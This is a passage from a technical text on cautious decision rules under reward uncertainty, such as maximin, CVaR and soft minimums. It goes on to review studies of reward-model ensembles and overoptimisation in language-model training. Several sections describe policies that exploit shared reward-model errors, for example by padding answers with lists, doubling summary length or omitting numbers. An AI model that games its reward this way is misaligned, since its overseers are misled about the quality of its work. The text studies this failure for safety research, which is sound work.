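When the posterior is large or continuous, an agent draws N samples from it and plans for the worst one, so a rare hypothesis affects the plan only if the agent draws it. The chance of drawing a hypothesis with probability p at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The table applies this formula to a maximin robot that samples from the four hypotheses, with percentages rounded.

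| Samples | H3 appears | H4 appears | Robot waits | Takes the detour | Takes the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 1% | 40% | 49% | 12% |
| 100 | 99% | 10% | 90% | 1% | 10% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 86% | 14% | 0% | 86% |

The robot is most likely to choose the detour with 10 samples, waiting with 100 and the shortcut with 2,000. Its beliefs are the same in each row, and only the number of samples, N, differs. As N grows, an average or CVaR estimated from the samples stabilizes, while the minimum can only stay the same or fall.

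Engineers call planning for the worst of N random samples the *scenario approach*. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) points out that N is the method's only tuning parameter, and that a very large N makes the solution robust to almost everything that could happen. *On Repetitive Scenario Design* (2016) places the method between true worst-case planning and planning that allows a small chance of failure, as a quantile rule does. So an agent that plans for the worst of its samples is using something close to a quantile objective, with N determining the level.

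The level depends on N and on how much freedom the planner has. Suppose a plan has a probability of more than ε of falling short of a promised return. By the basic calculation in *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026), the chance that the plan still meets that return in all N independent samples is at most (1 − ε)^N. With 100 samples and ε = 0.05, that chance is at most about 0.6 per cent.

This is right for a plan fixed in advance, but a planner picks the plan that looks best on the samples, so it needs more samples for the same assurance. If the problem is convex with d decision variables, at most d of the samples determine the solution. The chance of a misleading result is then at most the chance of getting fewer than d heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. The errand robot has three variables if it may randomise (two free probabilities and the promised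 return), which raises the 0.6 per cent to about 12 per cent. A policy with 1,000 variables would need well over 20,000 samples for the bound to be useful at ε = 0.05.

A designer who wants a quantile rule would do better to choose the level explicitly, because otherwise a faster computer will change how the robot behaves.

### A misplaced zero that looks like an outlier

The low-impact AI described earlier plans for the worst of many utility functions, so a single function can also dominate its plan. If one function's scores all lie far below the others', only raising that function's score can raise the minimum, so the AI will focus on it and neglect everything else. Setting every function to 0 at shutdown mostly prevents this, but one function may still be much harder to raise than the rest and take up most of the AI's effort.

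A function with such low scores looks like an outlier, but its zero may simply be in the wrong place. A designer can tell the cases apart by looking at the gaps between plans instead of the level of the returns:

1. Take the difference between the best and worst returns under the suspicious hypothesis, using a few sensible plans. If this range is ordinary, only the zero is extreme.
2. If the range is very large, check a choice on which all the hypotheses should agree, such as the value of delivering a parcel along a familiar path. If that value is inflated by the same factor, the problem is the unit.
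3. If the familiar choice has its usual value and only the disputed gaps are huge, the hypothesis really does claim that the stakes are high.

Suppose a familiar delivery is worth 5 points under H1, H2 and H3. The last two rows are variants of H4.

| Hypothesis | Returns of A, B, C | Range | Familiar delivery | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H3 | 0, −2, −20 | 20 | 5 | Nothing unusual |
| H4 | −50, −40, −30 | 20 | 5 | Low zero |
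| H4, stretched | −1,000, −800, −600 | 400 | 100 | Inflated unit |
| H4, high stakes | −450, −250, −50 | 400 | 5 | Real outlier |

H4 determined the robot's plan even though its returns span a range no larger than H3's. If the designer adds 50 to all of H4's returns, they become 0, 10 and 20, and the maximin plan is again to wait.

The −50 may correctly reflect that the person waiting for the medicine is already badly off if H4 is true. But the 30 points are lost under every plan, so it is hard to see why they should affect the robot's choice.

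CVaR limits the damage from a misplaced zero, which can at most guarantee H4 0.5 per cent of every plan's tail. Once H4 is in every tail, lowering all its returns by another million points subtracts 5,000 points from every plan's CVaR at q = 0.20, so the choice of plan stays the same.

### Dropping hypotheses below a threshold

The simplest remedy is to remove unlikely hypotheses before taking the minimum. With a probability threshold of 0.01, the robot drops H4 and waits. With a threshold of 0.06, it also drops H3 and takes the detour.

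But a threshold's effect depends on how finely the designer divides the hypotheses. If the designer replaced H3 with fifty variants that differed slightly on how ruinous crossing is, each would have a probability of 0.001. A threshold of 0.01 would keep the single H3 but remove all fifty variants. The problem is worse with a list of 2,000 equally likely samples, because the threshold would remove every one.

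A relative threshold prevents the set from becoming empty. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) uses one for an agent that imitates a person. The agent ranks its models of the person by posterior probability and keeps each model whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that model and all the models ranked above it. For the errand, the ratios are 1 for H1, 0.16 for H2, 0.05 for H3 and 0.001 for H4, so an α of 0.01 drops only H4.

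The imitator then gives each action the lowest probability that any remaining model assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the person to choose with the leftover probability. In a toy example, the imitator chose restaurants for a travel agency's fussy clients and had about half a million models of the employee it was imitating. With α at 10⁻¹⁴, it asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client left in any of 20 runs.

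Lowering α keeps more models, but it also raises the bound that Cohen and colleagues prove on the agent's requests for help. The bound grows with 1/α³, so making α ten times smaller makes it a thousand times larger. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence unfortunate and don't know whether a better proof would remove it.

### Keeping a fixed share of the posterior

An agent can also add hypotheses to a set, most probable first, until the set holds a chosen share β of the posterior, and then plan for the worst hypothesis in the set. Cohen and Hutter (2020) define such an agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Its hypotheses are models of the whole world, including the rewards it will receive. They call an agent with β = 0.95 "95% pessimistic".

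| β | Hypotheses kept | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | H1 | Shortcut |
| 0.90 | H1, H2 | Detour |
| 0.95 | H1, H2, H3 | Wait |
| 0.9995 | H1, H2, H3, H4 | Shortcut |

The plan can change abruptly because each hypothesis is either in the set or out of it. H1 and H2 have a combined probability of 0.949, so raising β from 0.94 to 0.95 adds H3 to the set and changes the plan from taking a detour to waiting. The result also depends on how the designer divides the hypotheses. If H1 were split into a hundred slightly different hypotheses, each with a probability of about 0.008, H3 would rank above all of them and enter the set at β = 0.15.

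Cohen and Hutter want a high β so that the set keeps models that predict zero reward after unprecedented events, which careless pruning could remove. Suppose E is an event that has never happened, such as the robot stepping on lava. The true model of the world has a twin that makes the same predictions until E occurs, then predicts zero reward forever. No observation before E can distinguish the two, so the twin's posterior probability stays at a fixed fraction of the true model's. As long as the twin is in the set, the worst-case value of causing E is zero, so the agent does something else.

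This protects the agent from disasters that nobody thought to describe, but the protection relies on a model with very little weight. If the true model has a probability of 0.5 and its twin starts out a thousand times less likely, the twin has a probability of 0.0005, so β must exceed 0.9995 to guarantee that the twin is included. Cohen and Hutter bound the chance that the agent ever causes E by (1 − β)/(c × w), where w is the prior probability of the true model and c is the twin's prior as a fraction of w. With those numbers as the priors and β at 0.99999, the bound is 2 per cent.

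Two features of the design protect this pessimistic agent from a hypothesis like H4. First, all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no model can have a zero point far below the others'. Second, if every plan has a worst-case value of zero, the agent hands the decision to a mentor, who may be a person. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of its asking for help falls towards zero. The errand robot has nobody to ask, so when every plan looks terrible, it takes the least terrible one.

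The full agent is a mathematical ideal that no computer could run in a complex world. Cohen and Hutter also mention a 2003 experiment by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good, although Gaskett's agent was guarding against bad luck rather than a wrong model.

### If the dropped hypothesis is the true one

The hypothesis an agent drops may be true, as people who dislike pruning point out, but keeping it also carries a risk. If the robot drops H4 and waits, it gives up 20 points with a probability of 0.001, or 0.02 points on average. If it keeps H4, maximin no longer protects it from H3. It then takes the shortcut and gives up 20 points under H3 with a probability of 0.05, or 1 point on average.

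Another version of the objection is that early evidence may mislead the agent into dropping the true model. The theorem by Cohen and colleagues shows that if the true model has prior probability w, the chance that the agent ever drops it is at most α/w. If α is 0.001, a true model with a prior of 0.05 has at most a 2 per cent chance of being dropped.

In Bayesian learning, a true hypothesis that starts with probability 0.05 has at most a one in fifty chance of ever falling to 0.001. This is because 1 divided by its probability never rises on average as new evidence arrives, though it may move up or down. That number starts at 20 and would have to reach 1,000, which is fifty times its starting value. Cohen and Hutter compare it to a share price. If a share with no expected gain reached fifty times its purchase price more often than one time in fifty, people could make money on average by buying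 it and selling at that point.

The theorem concerns models of a person's behaviour, but this argument also applies to reward hypotheses if the agent's assumptions about how the evidence arises are correct. The argument doesn't help when a hypothesis starts with almost no weight. For H4, with a prior of 0.001, an α of 0.001 gives a bound of 100 per cent. Reducing that to 1 per cent requires an α of 0.00001, and at that setting the robot would keep H4 today and still have the problem it causes.

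The objection is strongest when the stakes are high. If waiting lost 20,000 points under H4 instead of 20, dropping H4 would lose 20 points on average, and no sensible designer would do it. A cut-off based on probability alone treats both cases the same way.

### Reducing a hypothesis's weight

Averaging and CVaR keep every hypothesis, and each one's influence depends on both its probability and its stakes. Splitting a hypothesis into variants with nearly the same returns hardly changes either score. At q = 0.20, the robot still takes the detour when H4's returns are multiplied by 100, but it takes the shortcut when they are multiplied by 135 or more. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a real, enormous loss should probably affect the plan, but returns that are large only because of an inflated unit should not, and CVaR treats the two the same way.

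CVaR also requires a fairly accurate probability for H4, whereas a cut-off only requires the designer to judge correctly whether H4 falls above or below it.

A *soft minimum* is another compromise. One version scores a plan by

−(1/k) × log(E[exp(−kX)])

where X is the plan's return and E averages over the posterior. When k is close to zero this is almost the plain average, and as k grows it approaches the minimum. Brown and colleagues note that their method for CVaR extends to this measure, known as entropic risk. With k = 0.1, the robot takes the detour, but with k = 1 it takes the shortcut, because the exponential makes H4's losses overwhelm everything else. At k = 1, making H4 a thousand times less likely has about the same effect as raising its returns by 7 points, so probability has some influence here, but not much.

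*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) estimates danger in a related way. A majority vote among hypotheses isn't safe, because a minority that predicts harm may still be right. The paper instead looks for hypotheses that are "cautious but plausible", using the posterior to weigh how cautious a hypothesis is against how likely it is. A simple version for the errand multiplies the loss under each hypothesis by that hypothesis's probability and takes the largest result for each plan. Waiting scores 0.05 (from H4), the detour 0.10 and the shortcut 1.00 (both from H3). The robot therefore waits, and H4 affects the scores without deciding the plan. But like maximin, this version depends on the zero point the designer chooses for each hypothesis.

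### When the true reward is missing from the set

These remedies help when the set includes hypotheses it shouldn't, but not when the true reward is missing from it. Suppose the detour runs past a hospital where the robot's noise does great harm, and none of the hypotheses includes a penalty for noise. The returns under each hypothesis are unchanged, so every rule makes the same choice as before.

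Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study this kind of gap for a single reward function. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, the agent's reward covers only some of them, and resources are limited. They find conditions under which an agent that keeps optimising such a reward makes the person arbitrarily badly off, because it takes resources from the attributes the reward leaves out.

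Adding more hypotheses doesn't help if they all omit the same consideration. A household robot's hypotheses might disagree about the relative value of speed and tidiness, but all leave out quiet. A plan that is faster and tidier because it is noisier scores higher under every hypothesis, so averaging, maximin and CVaR all rank it above the quieter plan. Because the hypotheses agree on this choice, the robot has no reason to be careful. Reward-model ensembles can fail in the same way if their members share an error.

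The way an agent represents the world can create such a gap. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that if Lavaland's terrains were encoded as colour values, probably none of their candidate rewards, which are weighted sums of features, would represent the true one well. Suppose the features are the amounts of red, green and blue, the lava is pure red, the grass is pure green, and the target is yellow, made by adding the two. A reward that gives the target 1 point and grass −0.2 must then give lava 1.2, because the values for lava and grass have to add up to the value for the target. Every hypothesis that is right about the target and the grass therefore makes lava more attractive than the target, so even a maximin robot would walk into the lava.

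More evidence may make matters worse. Bayes' theorem only divides probability among the hypotheses on the list, so the robot can become nearly certain of whichever wrong hypothesis fits best. A designer can sometimes notice that none of the hypotheses predict people's behaviour well. But that check fails when the missing part of the reward concerns something that has not come up yet, such as lava, which was absent from Alice's training map.

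The guarantees from Cohen and Hutter and from Cohen and colleagues both assume that the agent's list of hypotheses includes the true one. Cohen and Hutter make this plausible by including every model that a computer could simulate, but this also makes their agent impossible to run. Cohen and colleagues accept that the assumption is unrealistic in many settings, and hope that an agent with a good approximation of the truth would still be fairly safe. Brown and colleagues say that their method doesn't guarantee safety, because it guards only against the agent's uncertainty about the representation it has learned.

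A designer can widen the set by adding, for each kind of unfamiliar thing, a hypothesis under which touching it is a disaster. This is a cruder version of the twin models, and it would keep a robot off the lava even if nobody had thought of lava. But each addition is another H4, an unlikely hypothesis with very low returns. Under CVaR, its effect depends on a probability and a loss that the designer has to invent. Under maximin, the robot has no acceptable plan if one such hypothesis makes standing still a disaster and others do the same for each way of moving.

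## Tests with ensembles of reward models

Training a language model against a learned reward tests these rules severely, because training searches a huge range of possible answers for the ones that score highest. If the reward model overrates some kind of answer, the language model learns to write that kind. An ensemble of reward models offers some protection if its members make different mistakes. Each member is a reward hypothesis, each answer is a plan, and the members' scores for an answer form its return vector.

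Developers usually give every hypothesis in an ensemble the same weight, unlike the errand robot's designer. If H1, H2 and H3 were an ensemble of three, the −20 would have a weight of one third instead of 5 per cent. The detour would then average 3 points and the shortcut −2.7, so even a robot that maximises the average would take the detour.

### The gold-model test

People can't score every answer that a model writes during training. In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton introduced a substitute, which Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, rebuilt with open-source models. It has four steps:

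1. The researchers take a large reward model, the *gold* model, and treat its scores as the truth.
2. A language model writes two answers to each of many prompts, and the gold model picks the better one.
3. The researchers train smaller reward models, the proxies, on those choices.
4. They optimise a language model against the proxies and track the gold score as they go.

If the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score falls, the language model is exploiting errors in the proxies. Researchers call this *overoptimisation*.

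Two common ways to optimise are *best-of-n sampling*, in which the language model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and reinforcement learning, which changes the model, usually with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. The usual measure of that movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the new model gives more of the answers that the old one rarely gave. For best-of-n, it is about log n − (n − 1)/n, or 2.5 for 32 answers and 8.4 for 12,500.

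### Mean, minimum and variance

Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and proxies with 7 million to 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five proxies, trained on the same data and differing only in random seed. In one version of the test, the researchers flipped 25 per cent of the gold model's choices, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

The tests compared three ways of combining the five scores for an answer: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple λ of the variance. Each has a weakness; the mean, for example, can be high because one member scores the answer far too high.

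Like the per-step planner in Lavaland, this rule is stricter than maximin over whole policies, because it takes the minimum for each answer separately. It can undervalue a policy whose answers each get a low score from a different ensemble member.

The variance penalty can reject an answer that every ensemble member scores higher than the alternative. With λ at 0.5, an answer that two members score at 1 and 11 gets 6 − 0.5 × 25 = −6.5, so it ranks below an answer that both score at 0.

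With best-of-n sampling and accurate labels, the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty all avoided overoptimisation and improved the final gold score by up to about 30 per cent over a typical single proxy reward model. With flipped labels, the improvement reached 70 to 75 per cent, and only the mean overoptimised.

The two cautious rules were less effective in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, they reduced overoptimisation but didn't end it. Adding a small penalty, with a weight of 0.01, ended it without noticeably lowering the gold score. With a single proxy, ending overoptimisation required a weight of 0.2, which lowered the gold score considerably.

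Coste and colleagues also measured how much the five proxy reward models disagreed. With flipped labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only by about 20 per cent with the variance penalty. Training on the mean had moved the policy towards answers that only some of the models scored highly. This is the experiment's best evidence that the choice of rule matters, and not only the number of reward models.

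### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion with human preference data. They compared two kinds of five-member ensemble. In one, the members started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the seed for preference training. In the other, the researchers also pretrained each member separately.

The table shows how often a larger reward model preferred the answer selected using the largest ensembles to an ordinary one. The language model chose from 64 candidates for summaries and 32 for dialogue. With a single reward model, the rate was 85.3 per cent for summaries and 77.9 per cent for dialogue.

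| Rule | Summaries, shared pretraining | Summaries, separate pretraining | Dialogue, shared pretraining | Dialogue, separate pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% | 79.0% | 79.8% |
| Minimum | 86.8% | 88.3% | 78.8% | 79.2% |

On summaries, the worst rule with separate pretraining did better than the best rule without it. On dialogue, the choice of rule mattered about as much as the pretraining. The mean did best in all four columns. With the smallest reward models, the cautious rules did slightly better on summaries, perhaps because those models' scores were noisier.

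Coste and colleagues searched up to 12,500 answers, while Eisenstein and colleagues chose from 64. A larger search gives a single faulty reward model many more chances to overrate a bad answer, so the minimum may be worth using only when the search is that large. But Eisenstein and colleagues also trained policies by reinforcement learning, which moves a model much further from its starting behavior than choosing from 64 answers does, and the cautious rules still had no consistent advantage over the mean.

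Those trained policies also showed where ensembles fail. In the dialogue data, about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists, but after training against an ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage they copied from the original. When the reward was for factual accuracy, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary with little information contains few errors.

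In each case, all the members gave high scores to the exaggerated feature. Members trained separately disagree about borderline answers, but far from the training data they may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Five members trained on the same comparisons are therefore a narrow hypothesis set, even when their random seeds differ from the start. Their agreement about an unfamiliar answer is weak evidence that people would like it.

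### Why a more cautious rule doesn't remove a shared error

If every member of the ensemble overrates lists by 3 points, a list's mean score is 3 points too high, and so are its minimum, median and CVaR. A variance penalty doesn't correct this, because the shared error doesn't change the variance.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, model this problem in general by writing each member's score for an answer as the sum of the answer's true quality, an offset for the prompt, and an error that depends on the answer. The offset is the same for every answer to a prompt, so only the errors can change which answer has the highest mean score. Each error has a part that all the members share and a part that differs between members, and averaging reduces only the second part.

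If the errors of J members have equal variance σ² and an average correlation ρ, the variance of their mean error is

σ² × (1 + (J − 1)ρ) / J

When ρ is 0.5, five members reduce the variance as much as 1.7 independent members would, and no ensemble, however large, can reduce it more than two independent members would. In a test with real reward models, Afrin and Shihab estimated that four members were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

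Disagreement among an ensemble's members doesn't reveal the error they all share. If five members all give lists 3 extra points, lists may be worth 3 points more, or all five may be wrong by 3 points. The scores are identical in both cases. Afrin and Shihab prove that an ensemble's scores cannot distinguish the two cases without outside evidence or further assumptions.

A larger search makes the remaining error more harmful. Suppose the mean error has variance v and its tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. If the language model picks the best of K answers, the expected overestimate, leaving aside the prompt's offset, is at most

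√(2v log K)

The bound is 2.6 standard deviations of the mean error for 32 answers and 4.3 for 12,500. With ρ at 0.5, even an unlimited ensemble would lower the bound by only 29 per cent compared with a single member. The optimiser's curse remains because adding reward models can't average away the error they share.

Afrin and Shihab also compared the rules directly, on school mathematics problems with known answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems, and five reward models scored them. At least one answer was correct for 44 of the problems. Selecting by the ensemble's mean score gave a correct answer 12 times, by its minimum score 13 times, and by the best single reward model's score 9 times. Random selection would have given a correct answer about four times.

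The mean and the minimum differed by only one problem, which is far too small a difference to favour either. Every rule missed most of the correct answers available. Averaged over all possible panels, five reward models chose slightly better answers than one and overestimated the quality of the chosen answers much less. But this was a single task with a weak language model, so it can't show that the rules would perform equally well elsewhere.

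### When the gold model is wrong

A program can check the answers to mathematics problems. Most uses of language models have no such check, and in those cases the gold model is itself a proxy for what people want. If the gold model scores flattery highly, the proxies trained on its choices will too, and a policy that flatters will look successful. The test can detect where a proxy differs from the gold model, but not errors they share.

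Eisenstein and colleagues saw signs of this. Their main evaluator was trained on the same human comparisons as the ensembles. When they used a prompted language model as the judge instead, they found more reward hacking in policies trained by reinforcement learning.

A gold model's errors can also make the ensemble look worse than it is. If the gold model overrates an answer by 2 points, every accurate member will seem to underrate it by 2 points, so the gold model's error will look like an error shared by the whole ensemble. Afrin and Shihab's estimate of 1.5 effective members has this weakness because they measured errors against another learned judge.

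One proposal is to use two gold models with independent errors. A researcher measures each ensemble member's errors against both, multiplies the two sets of errors together and averages the products. Noise that appears in only one gold model cancels out, while the members' own shared errors remain.

The method worked in simulations but is harder to apply with real judges. The two that Afrin and Shihab tried had a rank correlation of 0.42 on the mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to rank answers in slightly opposite orders. A designer's conclusions about which policies had improved would therefore depend on which judge was used as the gold model. Two judges could also share an error, which the calculation would not remove. An exact check and a learned judge make a better pair, but exact checks exist only for some tasks.

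### A minimum over trained policies

Barla and colleagues apply a worst-case rule to direct preference optimisation (DPO), using versions of a language model trained on separate parts of the data. Their combined policy gives each answer a probability proportional to the lowest probability that any version assigns to it, after correcting each version's baseline for the prompt.

There are too many possible answers to add up these minimums, so the exact method uses rejection sampling. One version proposes an answer, and the method either accepts it or tries again. Ignoring the correction for the zero, if that version gives the answer a probability of 0.4 and the lowest probability from any version is 0.1, the method accepts it one time in four. This takes longer when the versions disagree, and Barla and colleagues suggest that a model could output "I do not know" after too many failures.

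Their proof, which covers a finite list of prompts and answers, shows that the amount of data needed depends on how well the data cover the answers of a good policy, not those of every possible policy. Ordinary DPO lacks this guarantee, so it may need data on bad answers that a good policy would never give.

In experiments on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for a few rounds of training and then fell. With enough versions, the worst-case method's win rate rose and then levelled off. The table compares it with two other methods designed to prevent overoptimisation, each at its best point in training.

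| Starting model | Worst case over versions | χ²PO | DPO with supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

These are useful gains, but none of the rival methods averaged over the same versions, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of taking the minimum from the benefit of having an ensemble. Also, an automatic judge decided the wins, so errors that the judge and the trained versions share could affect the results.

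The experiments also differ considerably from what the theorem describes. Even for only 1,000 prompts with 100 possible answers each, the theorem requires 67 versions for 95 per cent confidence, whereas the experiments needed two or three. Adding more lowered the win rate for both 7-billion-parameter models because each version then learned from less data. For speed, the large experiments took the minimum one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, which only approximates the policy in the theorem.

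Splitting the data should make the versions more varied than changing the seed does. But they all start from the same pretrained model, and Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that such versions will still share many errors.

### Changing less where the members disagree

Banerjee and colleagues use disagreement to decide how far a policy may move. Ordinary reinforcement learning charges the same price for changing the probability of any answer. Their method multiplies that price by the variance of the answer's reward estimates, so the policy tries to maximise the average of

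r(x, y) − σ²(x, y) × log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

Here r is the mean reward, σ² is its variance, π is the new policy and π₀ is the reference policy. A variance penalty like the one Coste and colleagues used pushes a policy away from answers on which the reward models disagree. This method instead keeps the probability of those answers near its original level, so an answer that the reference policy often gave may remain common.

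As with plain averaging, adding a constant to every answer's reward for a prompt doesn't change the best policy. (The paper's formula for the best policy does depend on that constant, because it leaves out a term that the objective requires.)

In the main test with an ensemble, Banerjee and colleagues used ten reward models to train GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and another reward model to stand in for the true reward. They trained 80 policies with the ordinary penalty and 80 with the variance-aware one. The average true rewards were 0.31 and 0.34, which is no clear difference. But 29 per cent of the ordinary policies did worse than the reference policy, compared with 5 per cent of the variance-aware ones.

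Part of this improvement may come from a stronger penalty overall. The ordinary objective weights the log-ratio by 1, while the new one weights it by σ². If the variances are mostly above 1, the new policies stay closer to the reference everywhere, not just where the reward is uncertain. A fair test would give the ordinary method an equally strong penalty on average.

Six more tests used prompted language models as judges. Each judge gave an interval for how people might score a text from 1 to 100, and training used a random point from the interval as the reward. The share of policies that fell below the reference dropped in all six tests, from 36 to 7 per cent in one but only from 48 to 41 per cent in another. The possible losses were small, because the policies' average rewards typically varied by less than half a point.

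In these six tests, the "true" reward was the midpoint of the judge's own interval. The results therefore show that the method handles random noise around a correct average, but not how it performs when the judge's whole interval is too high or too low, which is the kind of error a policy learns to exploit.

### Reward models that predict quantiles

A single reward model can also estimate a low quantile, if it learns from numerical ratings by *quantile regression*. During training, a prediction y for an answer with rating x has a loss of

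q(x − y) if x is above y, and (1 − q)(y − x) if x is below y

With q at 0.10, the penalty for predicting one point too high is nine times the penalty for predicting one point too low. The prediction therefore settles near the level that 90 per cent of the ratings exceed. One network can predict many quantiles at once, and the average of the lowest ones approximates CVaR.

These quantiles describe the spread of the ratings, not uncertainty about the reward function. If nine people in ten enjoy a joke and the tenth finds it offensive, the joke's 5 per cent quantile is low even when the designer knows exactly what everyone thinks. More ratings would make the estimate of that quantile more accurate without raising it. Planning for the low quantile protects the people who would dislike an answer most, but it doesn't guard against the network's mistakes about unfamiliar answers, because the same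 network predicts every quantile.

### Conservatism about the policy

Staying close to a reference policy is a different kind of caution from planning across reward hypotheses. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that staying close to the reference can backfire. They used DPO to train a 14-billion-parameter model at three levels of β, which controls how strongly training holds the policy near the reference. They then trained each version further on the average score of three reward models and measured its true accuracy on mathematics problems.

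They define damage as the total amount by which growth in the proxy reward exceeded growth in accuracy, ignoring the periods when accuracy grew faster. It rose with β:

| β | Damage |
|---|---|
| 0.31 | 31.1 |
| 1.00 | 43.0 |
| 2.38 | 145.8 |

This is weak evidence that conservatism increases reward hacking. Sahoo and colleagues report a perfect rank correlation with p below 0.05, but three values have only six possible orders, so chance alone would produce this order a sixth of the time. The strength of the penalty in the second stage also depended on β, so the three runs differed in both stages and the comparison can't show that the first caused the damage.

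The measure of damage is also unstable because it divides each reward by its starting value, which produces enormous numbers when that value is near zero. In the run with the lowest β, the gap between the two growth figures reached about −3 million. A negative gap means that accuracy grew faster than the proxy reward, which is the opposite of reward hacking.

Sahoo and colleagues suggest that a high β makes the policy's answers less varied, which leaves it fewer ways to make real improvements. But word choice, by their measure, was almost equally varied at all three levels after DPO, and in the second stage it became slightly more varied for the most conservative policy. Their explanation therefore has little support, but whether a restrictive first stage makes later training worse deserves a larger test.

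Even a firm result would not count against maximin or CVaR, because all three runs averaged the reward models' scores and so didn't vary caution about the reward. Distance from the reference policy doesn't measure that caution. A policy can stay very close to its reference while relying completely on one reward function, and a maximin policy can move far from it if every hypothesis favours the move.

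## Choosing how cautious to be

Every rule between averaging and maximin has a parameter that the designer must set. This is the tail fraction q for CVaR and the quantile objective, and the weight λ on the average for a mixture of the average and the lowest return. The table shows the two settings at which the errand robot changes its plan. It waits below the lower setting, takes the detour between the two, and takes the shortcut above the upper one.

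| Rule | Lower setting | Upper setting | Both settings with H3 × 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR (q) | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.05 and 0.31 |
| Quantile objective (q) | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 and 0.20 |
| λ × mean + (1 − λ) × minimum | 0.27 | 0.91 | 0.004 and 0.06 |

For example, when q is above 0.20, the detour's CVaR is 6 − 0.55/q and the shortcut's is 10 − 2.7/q. The two are equal when q is about 0.54.

A designer who uses CVaR doesn't need an exact value of q, because the robot takes the detour at any q between 0.07 and 0.54. Brown and colleagues give 0.9 to 1 as the typical range of α in risk-sensitive applications, which means a q of at most 0.10. That range doesn't settle the choice, because the robot takes the detour at an α of 0.90 and waits at 0.95.

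The last column shows what happens if the designer multiplies every return under H3 by 0.01. With q at 0.40, a robot that plans for CVaR switches from the detour to the shortcut, although its evidence and its q are the same as before. The effect on λ is even larger. So a value of q or λ means little until the designer has fixed the zero and the unit of each hypothesis. (The quantile settings stay the same here only because the detour and the shortcut still have their lowest returns under H3.)

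### The price of caution

A designer can plot each plan's average return against its return in the tail. The *efficient frontier* is the set of plans for which no alternative improves one of these measures without making the other worse. If the lowest return is the tail measure, all three errand plans are on the frontier:

| Plan | Average return | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|
| A: wait | 0 | 0 |
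| B: detour | 5.45 | −2 |
| C: shortcut | 7.3 | −20 |

Moving from the shortcut to the detour lowers average return by 1.85 points and improves the worst case by 18 points. Moving from the detour to waiting lowers average return by another 5.45 points but improves the worst case by only 2.

A designer who chooses the weight λ is willing to give up at most λ/(1 − λ) points of worst-case return for one more point of average return. The detour replaces waiting when this ratio reaches 2/5.45, or 0.37, and the shortcut replaces the detour when it reaches 18/1.85, or 9.7. These ratios correspond to the λ values of 0.27 and 0.91 in the first table.

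The frontier shows how much average return the designer gives up for each amount of caution, but the designer still has to choose a point on it. In Brown and colleagues' machine-replacement test, giving up a little average return improved CVaR a lot. That is a good argument against pure averaging, but it doesn't settle how cautious to be. The frontier also depends on the tail measure. With CVaR at q = 0.20, the detour beats waiting on both average return and CVaR, so no value of λ makes the robot wait.

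### An adversary who has to pay

The adversary in CVaR can raise any hypothesis's probability by a factor of up to 1/q at no cost, but can't go beyond that limit. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, remove the limit and charge the adversary for departing from the posterior. Applied to plans, their rule gives a plan the value

min over w of w₁X₁ + … + w_N X_N + β × [w₁ log(w₁/p₁) + … + w_N log(w_N/p_N)]

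X_i, p_i and w_i have the same meanings as in the CVaR game. The bracketed term is the KL divergence between the adversary's weights and the posterior, and β is the penalty per unit of divergence.

At the minimum, the adversary can't gain by moving a little weight from one hypothesis to another. This requires X_i + β log(w_i/p_i) to be the same for every hypothesis, so

w_i = p_i exp(−X_i/β) / C, where C = E[exp(−X/β)]

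It follows that β log(w_i/p_i) equals −X_i − β log C. When we put this into the plan's value, the returns cancel and leave

−β log E[exp(−X/β)]

This is the soft minimum from the discussion of extreme hypotheses, with β in place of 1/k. At β = 10, the adversary raises H3's probability from 0.05 to 0.47 for the shortcut. The shortcut is then worth 2.4 points and the detour is worth 5.3.

A high β keeps the adversary close to the posterior and the value close to the average, while a β near zero gives the minimum. If the agent's beliefs about the return are Gaussian, with mean μ and variance σ², the value is exactly μ − σ²/(2β). This is the variance penalty that Coste and colleagues used for reward-model ensembles, with coefficient 1/(2β). If the errand robot must pick a single plan without randomising, it waits when β is below about 0.67 and takes the shortcut when β is above about 18.4.

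Hahami and colleagues apply the formula to each of a language model's answers separately. For simplicity, they set β equal to the coefficient that already limits how far training can move the model from its reference policy, though they note that the two coefficients serve different purposes and needn't be equal. As a result, raising β keeps the model closer to its reference policy but also weakens the adversary, which makes the reward less cautious.

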